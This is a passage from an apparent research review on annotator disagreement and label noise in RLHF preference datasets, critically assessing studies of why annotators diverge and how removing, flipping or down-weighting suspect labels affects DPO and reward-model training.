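Zhang and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind diverging preferences. They developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of them then coded 50 more from each to see whether they agreed. A pair could have several causes. The commonest were:

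| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

In MultiPref, 20% of the disagreements involved two responses that both refused the user's request, but in different ways. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotator error.

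Their "errors" category covers made-up facts, broken output and other flaws in the responses, not mistakes by annotators. These flaws can lead to annotator mistakes, as when one annotator misses a false statement that another notices, but also to honest disagreement about how much a flaw matters. The list has no category for an annotator who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button, so the coding could not have shown many such cases.

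The coders also looked only at pairs on which annotators had disagreed. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so someone looking for a reason for a disagreement will often point to length. Coding a sample of pairs with unanimous votes would have shown whether length differs less when people agree. The coders agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

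In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) did a similar exercise on HH. Three members of their lab relabeled 160 pairs, 80 from the helpfulness data and 80 from the harmlessness data, and could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. The majority preferred the response HH marks as rejected on 25% of pairs and considered both responses bad on another 25%. All three gave different answers on fewer than 5%.

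The majority therefore preferred the chosen response or liked both in at most half of the pairs. So when the lab members picked a winner, they contradicted the original label at least a third of the time, which is consistent with Anthropic's 63% agreement rate. With 160 pairs, the 25% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so its interval overlaps the upper end of the range from model-based audits.

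Yeh and colleagues then coded the pairs on which the three lab members disagreed. They attributed 37% to different thresholds, such as how serious a flaw must be to matter, 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions that lacked context, and only 2% to mislabeling. The published breakdown leaves out obvious mistakes, which all three members would reject, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many HH labels are wrong. Obvious mistakes would instead be among the 25% on which the majority preferred the rejected response.

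In one such mistake, a user says that board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other suggestions. The chosen response talks about board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, a hike or cooking together, so the label would be hard to defend as a matter of taste.

The pairs with two bad responses are a different problem because the original annotators had to choose one anyway. Both responses were harmful in 39% of these pairs, and both were wrong or irrelevant in 36%. The labels may be close to random without being mistakes, and relabeling can't improve them because neither response should be preferred.

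### Whether models can find the pairs that divide people

If people's disagreements fell on pairs with small reward gaps, a developer could find them without collecting extra votes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models trained on each dataset. They ranked pairs from the smallest reward gap to the largest and measured how often a pair on which strong preferences diverged ranked above one on which they did not. The ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 44% and 49%, even when trained on every annotator's vote, while guessing would score 50%.

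Reward models that also predicted how much people would differ did better, with the best scoring 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. Like the ordinary reward models, a language model used as a judge failed to distinguish pairs on which annotators diverged from pairs on which they agreed. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed pairs.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found the same mismatch in HH. They labeled the pairs with small language models, of at most 8 billion parameters, by comparing how predictable the two responses were under each model. The pairs on which two models strongly disagreed overlapped very little with those on which two students did, with an overlap below 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

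These results weaken any argument that treats a small reward gap as evidence that a pair is ambiguous to people. People can agree on pairs that a reward model scores almost equally and disagree on pairs with a large gap.

### The same person asked twice

When two people disagree, each may have a stable preference, or either might have answered differently on another day. Asking the same person again can distinguish these cases. Dsouza and Kovatchev came close to this by having each student score the same responses one by one from 1 to 5, at a different time and in a new order. The higher score shows which response the student should have preferred.

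When students scored two responses separately and also compared them directly, their scores and their comparison gave the same verdict only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed. The two methods gave opposite winners 12% of the time, compared with 19% for two different students. If all the disagreement came from stable differences in taste, people would rarely contradict themselves. Part of the 12% may come from the change of task, because people notice different things when they score a response alone than when they compare it with another.

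The pairs that the students disagreed on also changed with the task. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' scores were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two tasks was 0.25, on the same scale as before, and the correlation between the amounts of disagreement was 0.2. Whether a pair is hard may therefore depend on the question and the people answering it, as well as on the responses. If so, label errors can't be consistently concentrated on the same pairs.

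Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked how consistently people rated near-duplicate items in two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale during their own conversations. In PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The typical annotator rated 56% of their near-duplicates at least 15 points apart in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

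The PRISM figure is unreliable. Only 65 of the 136 conflicts in the main analysis involve the same response to the same prompt. In the other 71, the responses differed, and annotators should give different responses different scores. The overall conflict rate also differs between two analyses that use the same similarity cutoff. It is 20% in the main results and about 55% in a robustness check.

In one strict case, a person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the conflicts to 44 in which the prompt, the response and the model that wrote it were identical. They judged 25 of these to be "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers people give when they have no opinion. Another 14 were preferences people seemed to have made up on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer on a celebrity was balanced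 or evasive.

Eighteen of the 44 were greetings or similar small talk. This fits the idea that people are least consistent when they have little reason to prefer one response over the other. But greetings are also what users repeat most often, so a search for exact repeats would find many of them anyway.

PluriHarms gives a clearer measure because three of its prompt pairs make essentially the same request in different words. Across 281 cases in which the same person rated both versions, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator rated one version of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other version 0.

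The shares can't be read as rates of error in preference labels, because they are based on ratings. A person whose scores drift by 20 points may still put two responses in the same order every time.

### A few bad annotators or everyone

If a few careless people produced most of the noise, a developer could find and exclude them, and the errors might well be a small share of the data. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided that by the variation among randomly chosen ratings from the same person. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings within the theme are about as scattered as their ratings in general.

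In PluriHarms, the ratios formed a continuous spread with no separate group of bad annotators. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences. In a statistical model of 97 annotators, differences between people accounted for about 11% of the variance those traits left unexplained, and differences between themes accounted for about half.

The ratio can overstate noise, because prompts on one theme can differ a great deal in how harmful they are, and a careful annotator should rate them differently. A theme whose prompts vary widely in harmfulness will have high ratios even if nobody makes a mistake, which may explain part of the large effect of theme. The result is good evidence against a distinct group of annotators who click at random, but weaker evidence that everyone is equally unreliable.

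Excluding the less consistent annotators would make the labels stricter as well as more consistent, because those with above-average ratios rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the rest did. Nothing in the data shows that the stricter view is correct.

Methods that estimate one reliability per annotator, such as RE-PO, can downweight a person who is often wrong. They have less to gain when all annotators are sometimes unsure in the same way, because they can't downweight one person for uncertainty that everyone shares.

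### Experts, crowd workers and shared mistakes

Comparing experts with crowd workers could show whether disputed labels are mistakes that better-trained people avoid. Yan and colleagues offer a little evidence that some are. They had GPT-4 judge 85 items, chosen mainly because trained staff and outside annotators had disagreed on them. GPT-4 matched the staff on 64% and the outside annotators on 44%. Its judgments may simply reflect the same standards as the staff's, but the result would also be expected if some disputes had a right answer that the staff found more often.

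In MultiPref, the choice of annotator group can change the label of a single pair, but these differences tend to average out over many pairs. *Whose Gold?* reports that replacing one group's labels with the other's left the ranking of six models unchanged. It estimates that the same replacement would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time, because with more models, more of them are nearly tied.

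Neither comparison checked the verdicts against verified answers, so neither can detect mistakes that both groups make. Agreement rates have the same limitation. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a response because they believe its fluent but false explanation. Two annotators will agree on that pair 82% of the time, more often than OpenAI's contractors did on average, although 90% of the labels are wrong. High agreement on difficult factual questions is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right. This also applies to agreement among language models, which *TaP* reports is above 90% on its comparisons.

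### Whether a minority vote is an error

Standard practice is to treat the majority's choice as the answer and the minority's as noise. Zhang and colleagues reject this, arguing that most dissent has an understandable reason. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some disagreement reflects real differences in values, but argue that developers must first find out whether an answer expresses any preference. Inattention alone doesn't explain the contradictions they found, because people who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves.

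Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, go further than Zhang and colleagues and argue that several answers can be valid at once. One person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya did, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Chua and colleagues had 20 Malaysian participants judge whether responses to 107 locally relevant prompts were acceptable, with three responses and three raters per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the raters accepted more than one response.

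The 79% figure does not show that participants agreed about which responses are valid. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if each participant had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. Chua and colleagues also chose topics on which cultural background was likely to matter, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary prompts.

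The high acceptance rate matters because a forced choice gives little information about quality when someone finds both responses acceptable. Someone else may then choose differently without making a mistake.

The dispute is partly about what the labels are for. If the goal is to learn what a population prefers, a sincere minority vote is correct, however unusual. If the goal is to apply a developer's written rules, such as putting safety before helpfulness, a vote that breaks them is an error, even if it is sincere and most people agree with it. Dsouza and Kovatchev gave their students no such rules, so by this standard most of the disagreements in their data can't be errors. The same 19% reversal rate would be more worrying if the students had received detailed instructions.

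Asking the same people about a pair again could, in some cases, show why they disagreed. Suppose people split 70 to 30. If everyone has the same weak preference and chooses with some randomness, those who voted with the minority will do so again only about 30% of the time. If the minority hold a different value, nearly all of them will repeat their choice. In both cases, a reward model trained on all the votes should learn a reward gap of about 0.85. Reversing the minority's labels would help only if those votes were mistakes, for instance by people who misread the prompt and would change their answer if told so.

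## Training on data with suspect labels removed, flipped or down-weighted

Repeated votes show how often people disagree, but not how much training on the minority votes harms the model. Researchers test this more directly by removing, flipping or down-weighting the suspect labels, retraining the model and checking whether it improves.

### What each outcome would imply

Suppose a cleaning method flags 1,000 labels on one kind of pair. A wrong label adds one vote for the worse response and a right label adds one for the better response, so the net votes for the better response are:

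| Wrong among 1,000 flagged | Left alone | Removed | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −800 | 0 | +800 |
| 700 | −400 | 0 | +400 |
| 300 | +400 | 0 | −400 |

Removal is never the best choice by this count. If a dataset's main fault were a few reversed labels and a method could find them, flipping those labels should help most, and removing a large share of all pairs should add little.

But each outcome has other explanations. Flipping can fail on a dataset full of errors if the method flags some kinds of pairs whose labels are mostly wrong and others whose labels are mostly right. Flipping then fixes most of the labels on the first kind but makes most of those on the second kind wrong, and removal may work better because the remaining labels are correct for both kinds. Flipping can also appear to succeed when the original labels were correct, if the model that chose the flips and the model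 that scores the result rate the same kinds of responses highly. Removal can help because both responses in the removed pairs were bad, or because the model trains for less time.

### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li built PrefCleanBench to compare 13 cleaning methods on HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it with DPO, and compared it with the same model trained on the uncleaned data. They scored the models' responses with a reward model that was not used in the cleaning.

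Five ways of finding suspect labels come in a removing and a flipping version. One uses GPT-4o's scores and another uses the average reward gap from eight models trained on the dataset. Two use a committee of six public reward models, and flag a label if all six reject it or if at least four do. The fifth compares how much the prompt helps a language model predict each response. The other three methods only remove data, based on the prompt or on the predictability of the chosen response. The average rewards were:

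| Method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Committee majority, removed | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Committee majority, flipped | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Unanimous committee, removed | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| Unanimous committee, flipped | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| GPT-4o, removed | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
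| GPT-4o, flipped | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Reward gap, removed | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flipped | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Predictability gap, removed | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| Predictability gap, flipped | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |
| Complex prompts kept | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Diverse prompts kept | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
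| Chosen response's predictability | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |

Removing suspect labels worked better than flipping them in 16 of 20 comparisons. Removal also worked better than training on the uncleaned data in 13 of 20 cases, while flipping did so in only three.

Two of those three were on HH. With the unanimous committee, the reward on HH rises from 6.001 to 6.278 with removal and to 6.842 with flipping, which is the pattern expected from reversed labels. So HH probably contains some reversed labels, which fits the audits. The other datasets show no such pattern.

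On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the labels that all six reward models reject roughly halved the reward, but removing the larger set that at least four reject, which includes all of those labels, raised it by a third. The choice of scoring model doesn't explain this, because the pattern was the same with two others, and neither does the number of wrong labels. Training on this dataset may be unstable, so that small changes to the data lead to very different behavior. Repeated runs would help settle this, but the tables give only one figure per setting.

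In other conditions, majority removal raised the reward in 30 of 32 combinations of training algorithm and dataset, and in 15 of 20 combinations of base model and dataset. It also raised the reward of robust DPO, which corrects for uniform flips, from 4.240 to 5.390 on HH. If uniform flips were the main problem and robust DPO had a suitable flip rate, removal should have produced a smaller gain.

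### What removal changes besides the labels

Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee majority had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Some of the flagged labels were correct, but many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The responses to these prompts were often generic or made up. Removing such a pair takes it out of the training data, while flipping its label leaves the poor prompt and responses in.

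*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) supports the same conclusion, reporting a strong correlation between prompt quality and response quality. The relabeled HH pairs in which both responses were bad are a related case.

Their explanation for the committee's advantage over GPT-4o is less convincing. When two responses are equally bad, GPT-4o has to pick one and keeps the pair about half the time. They argue that the committee's votes on such pairs are mixed, which makes removal more likely. But removal takes at least four of the six votes. If the models voted independently and at random, they would remove only 34% of these pairs, fewer than GPT-4o would. The committee must have some other advantage, perhaps better judgment on pairs where one response is better.

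The two methods that select prompts give the clearest evidence that a gain from removing data doesn't show the removed labels were wrong. They keep 6,000 prompts for their complexity or variety, without using the labels. On HH that discards about 96% of the data, yet the average reward rose from 6.001 to about 6.7. Most of the discarded labels can't have been harmful errors, since GPT-4o, the reward-gap models and the committee all treat most HH labels as correct.

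Training time is one possible reason. With one pass over the data and 64 pairs per update, DPO makes about 2,500 updates on the full HH training set but only about 94 on 6,000 pairs, so the model has less chance to drift from its starting point. Cleaning also changes the earlier imitation stage, because flipping a label makes the model imitate the response the annotator rejected. The benchmark does not include a comparison with the same number of pairs removed at random, which would separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of choosing the right pairs.

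### The claim that removing 20% to 30% works best

The reward-gap and predictability-gap methods require choosing how much data to remove. Yeh and Li tried removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and concluded that the best share is between 20% and 30%. They note that this matches the known amount of noise in datasets such as HH, which was estimated in the audit with ten reward models.

Their own results don't support the conclusion. These are the shares that gave the best result:

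| Dataset | Reward gap: win-tie rate | Reward gap: average reward | Predictability gap: win-tie rate | Predictability gap: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| HelpSteer2 | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The best share was 20% or 30% in eight of 16 cases, as would be expected from picking one of the four shares at random. On HH, removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% by reward gap gave average rewards of 6.143, 5.931, 6.333 and 6.057. This up-and-down pattern looks more like variation between runs than a peak at the true error rate. It also suggests that differences of a few tenths mean little, although majority removal's gain of 1.29 on HH is much larger than that.

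### Weak points in the scoring

The benchmark's second measure is the win-tie rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4o rates the response from the model trained on cleaned data at least as highly as the other model's. Ties count in favor of cleaning, so two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would score 65%. Counting ties this way makes almost every method look helpful. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates of at least 58%, yet ten of them lowered the average reward.

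The win-tie rate is also measured on only 200 test prompts, so its margin of error is more than six points. That margin is too wide to distinguish majority removal (70.5%) from majority flipping (69.5%) on HH. For the two methods with an adjustable share, the main results use the best of the four shares, in most cases the one with the highest win-tie rate. Even if all four shares were equally good, picking the highest of four noisy results could overstate the rate by about three points.

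Using the same model to clean the data and score the results is a smaller problem than it might seem. GPT-4o did both, but the cleaning methods that used it had some of the lowest win-tie rates on HH and HelpSteer2. The main scoring reward model was not on the committee, but one of the two extra scorers is a smaller relative of a committee member. Even separately trained reward models can give high scores to the same kinds of responses, so a higher average reward may not reflect an improvement people would notice. On UltraFeedback, the related scorer rated the model trained on uncleaned data above all 13 alternatives.

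### Flipping after a closer check

Song and colleagues flipped labels more selectively. After Gemini 3.1 Pro had checked the flagged HH labels, they trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO on four versions of the data and tested each model on 8,535 held-out pairs:

| Training data | Accuracy on the original test labels |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.45% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% |
| Every flagged pair deleted, with no check by Gemini | 68.79% |
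| Confirmed errors flipped, or deleted if both labels in a matched pair were faulty | 68.96% |

The results rank in the order expected if the labels were reversed, but flipping beat deletion by only about 17 test pairs. Each version had one full training run, and the version with confirmed errors deleted used an earlier build of the training software. The third version excluded 8,344 pairs, including 4,969 that Gemini had cleared, and performed no worse for it. Removing several thousand sound labels evidently does little harm in a dataset of 160,000.

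The repair covered about 3,900 labels, roughly a sixth of the number Gemini would reject, as estimated from the random sample. The half-point gain is therefore weak evidence of what correcting all of them would do. On test pairs whose labels Gemini itself had reversed, the best version gained 3.5 points, but that gain partly measures how well the model had learned Gemini's preferences.

A 2026 method makes a much stronger case for flipping. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, let training decide how far to keep, reverse or neutralize each label. They take the label's implicit reward gap, subtract a running average and divide by a running standard deviation. A high result favors keeping the label, a low one favors flipping it, and one near zero favors treating the pair as a tie. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback and removed parts of the method in turn:

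| Version | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| No treatment of ties | 57.6% |
| Uncertain labels down-weighted, none flipped | 53.4% |
| No flipping | 51.6% |

Flipping labels seems to matter far more than handling ties. But the averages cover only four of the seven test sets, chosen because they show the clearest trend. On two of the other three, the full method did worse than DPO. One of the four has only 80 prompts, but the full method is still six points ahead of the version without flipping when that set is excluded.

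The gain doesn't establish that many UltraFeedback labels are reversed. The method subtracts the average gap, so a label that the model agrees with, but less strongly than average, counts as evidence for flipping. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B in which 5% of the labels were deliberately reversed, flipping received 26.5% of the total weight. Cho and colleagues warn that the weights are not an audit of the dataset. Mixing the loss for a label with the loss for its opposite is also a form of label smoothing, with a different amount for each pair. Some of the gain may therefore come from restraining large reward gaps, although rescaling the gaps without flipping gave only 51.2%, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

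### R³M on unaltered data

R³M caps the influence of suspect labels instead of removing or flipping them. Bukharin and colleagues tested it on HH and the Reddit summaries without adding errors, again with Claude 3 as the judge and 800 test prompts. A response won against the starting model's only if Claude preferred it in both orders:

| Method | Dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.88% | 57.71% |
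| R³M with DPO | 64.13% | 62.13% |
| Simple filtering, then DPO | 55.13% | 62.63% |
| DPO with dropout | 61.88% | 53.88% |
| SLiC-HF | 62.25% | 58.38% |

Simple filtering trains a DPO model, keeps only the pairs whose reward gap exceeds a threshold and trains again, which takes twice the computation. It did slightly better than R³M on summaries but nearly five points worse than plain DPO on dialogue. One explanation is that the dialogue dataset, HH, has fewer bad labels than the summaries, as R³M's flags suggest, so filtering did more harm than good. Another is that the threshold also discards close pairs with correct labels, which may matter more for dialogue.

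R³M's win rate is a little over four points higher than DPO's on both tasks. That is slightly less than two standard errors if the two win rates are independent, so neither result is conclusive alone, although both favor R³M. The paper also reports win rate minus loss rate, from which the loss rates can be calculated. R³M lost 11.5% of dialogue comparisons and 11.1% of summary comparisons, while DPO lost 11.2% and 9.0%. R³M's extra wins therefore came from having fewer ties.

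R³M's gain also wasn't proportional to the share of labels it flagged. It flagged nine times as large a share in the summaries as in the dialogues, yet improved the win rate by about the same amount. On dialogue, two methods that don't model label errors achieved about half of R³M's gain: SLiC-HF, which uses a different preference loss, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to limit overfitting. Some of R³M's benefit may therefore come from fitting all the labels less closely rather than from identifying the wrong ones.

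### Whether hard pairs help or hurt

Several studies find that training on close pairs makes models worse. The labels on these pairs may be unreliable, but even correct labels on close pairs can harm training. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, split UltraFeedback into three groups by how far apart a language model had rated the two responses. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The larger the difference in ratings, the better the trained model.

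They attribute this partly to a side effect of DPO. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so training can lower it while making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. This tends to happen when the two responses are very similar, even when the pair is labeled correctly. Removing similar pairs would then help even if none were mislabeled.

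Pang and colleagues kept the close pairs but trained on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on the clearer pairs, from easiest to hardest, and then trains the model to imitate the chosen responses from the 7,387 closest pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, MixDPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO. The win rate was lower when they ran the same first stage but discarded the close pairs. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored below DPO with the same base model.

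The imitation stage ignores the rejected response, so the result shows that the chosen responses in close pairs are worth imitating, but not that the labels are right. If two responses are almost equally good, imitating the worse one does little harm. When the share of pairs sent to imitation was raised to about half the dataset, the adjusted win rate fell to 3.8%. Many pairs with modest rating differences evidently carry preference information that DPO can use.

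*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that a preference pair's value depends on the model and the training method, and is not a fixed property of the data.

Reward models don't have DPO's side effect, so they give a cleaner test. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, followed the loss on each HH label over several passes of training. They call a pair robust if its loss stays low, non-robust if its loss is high and the model usually contradicts the label, and ambiguous if its loss fluctuates and the model's choice is close to random. They trained a reward model on half of the dataset chosen by each criterion, then used it to train a language model. GPT-4 compared the results with reference responses:

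| Reward model trained on | Helpfulness: wins minus losses | Harmlessness: wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robust half | +19 points | +47 points |
| Full dataset | +7 points | +20 points |
| Non-robust half | −10 points | +14 points |
| Ambiguous half | −22 points | +5 points |

Training on half the data gave better results than training on all of it, and the ambiguous half did worst on both tasks. Reversed labels would be concentrated in the non-robust half, so that half should have done worst if they were the main problem. But the language model trained with the non-robust half still won more often than it lost on harmlessness. The comparison is imprecise because three halves of one dataset must overlap. Most pairs have low loss, so the non-robust half must also contain many ordinary pairs. As with the ten-model audit, labels that go against the general pattern aren't necessarily wrong.

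Zhang, Jing and colleagues then trained two reward models together. Each model chose low-loss pairs for the other to train on, and easier pairs came first. With no errors added to the data, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 66.5% to 77.6%. Ordering the pairs from easy to hard without removing any achieved about two-thirds of that gain, reaching 73.7%. Accuracy varied little with the share of pairs removed, staying between 75.3% and 77.6% whether each model dropped 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of each batch.

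Ties are a clearer case of ambiguity. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores. As the share of ties rose, their method's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points, so arbitrary labels on ties seem to hurt ordinary DPO. Real disagreement between people was much harder for the method to detect. On MultiPref, the average weight it gave to treating a pair as a tie was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they disagreed and 0.100 when most of them called a tie.
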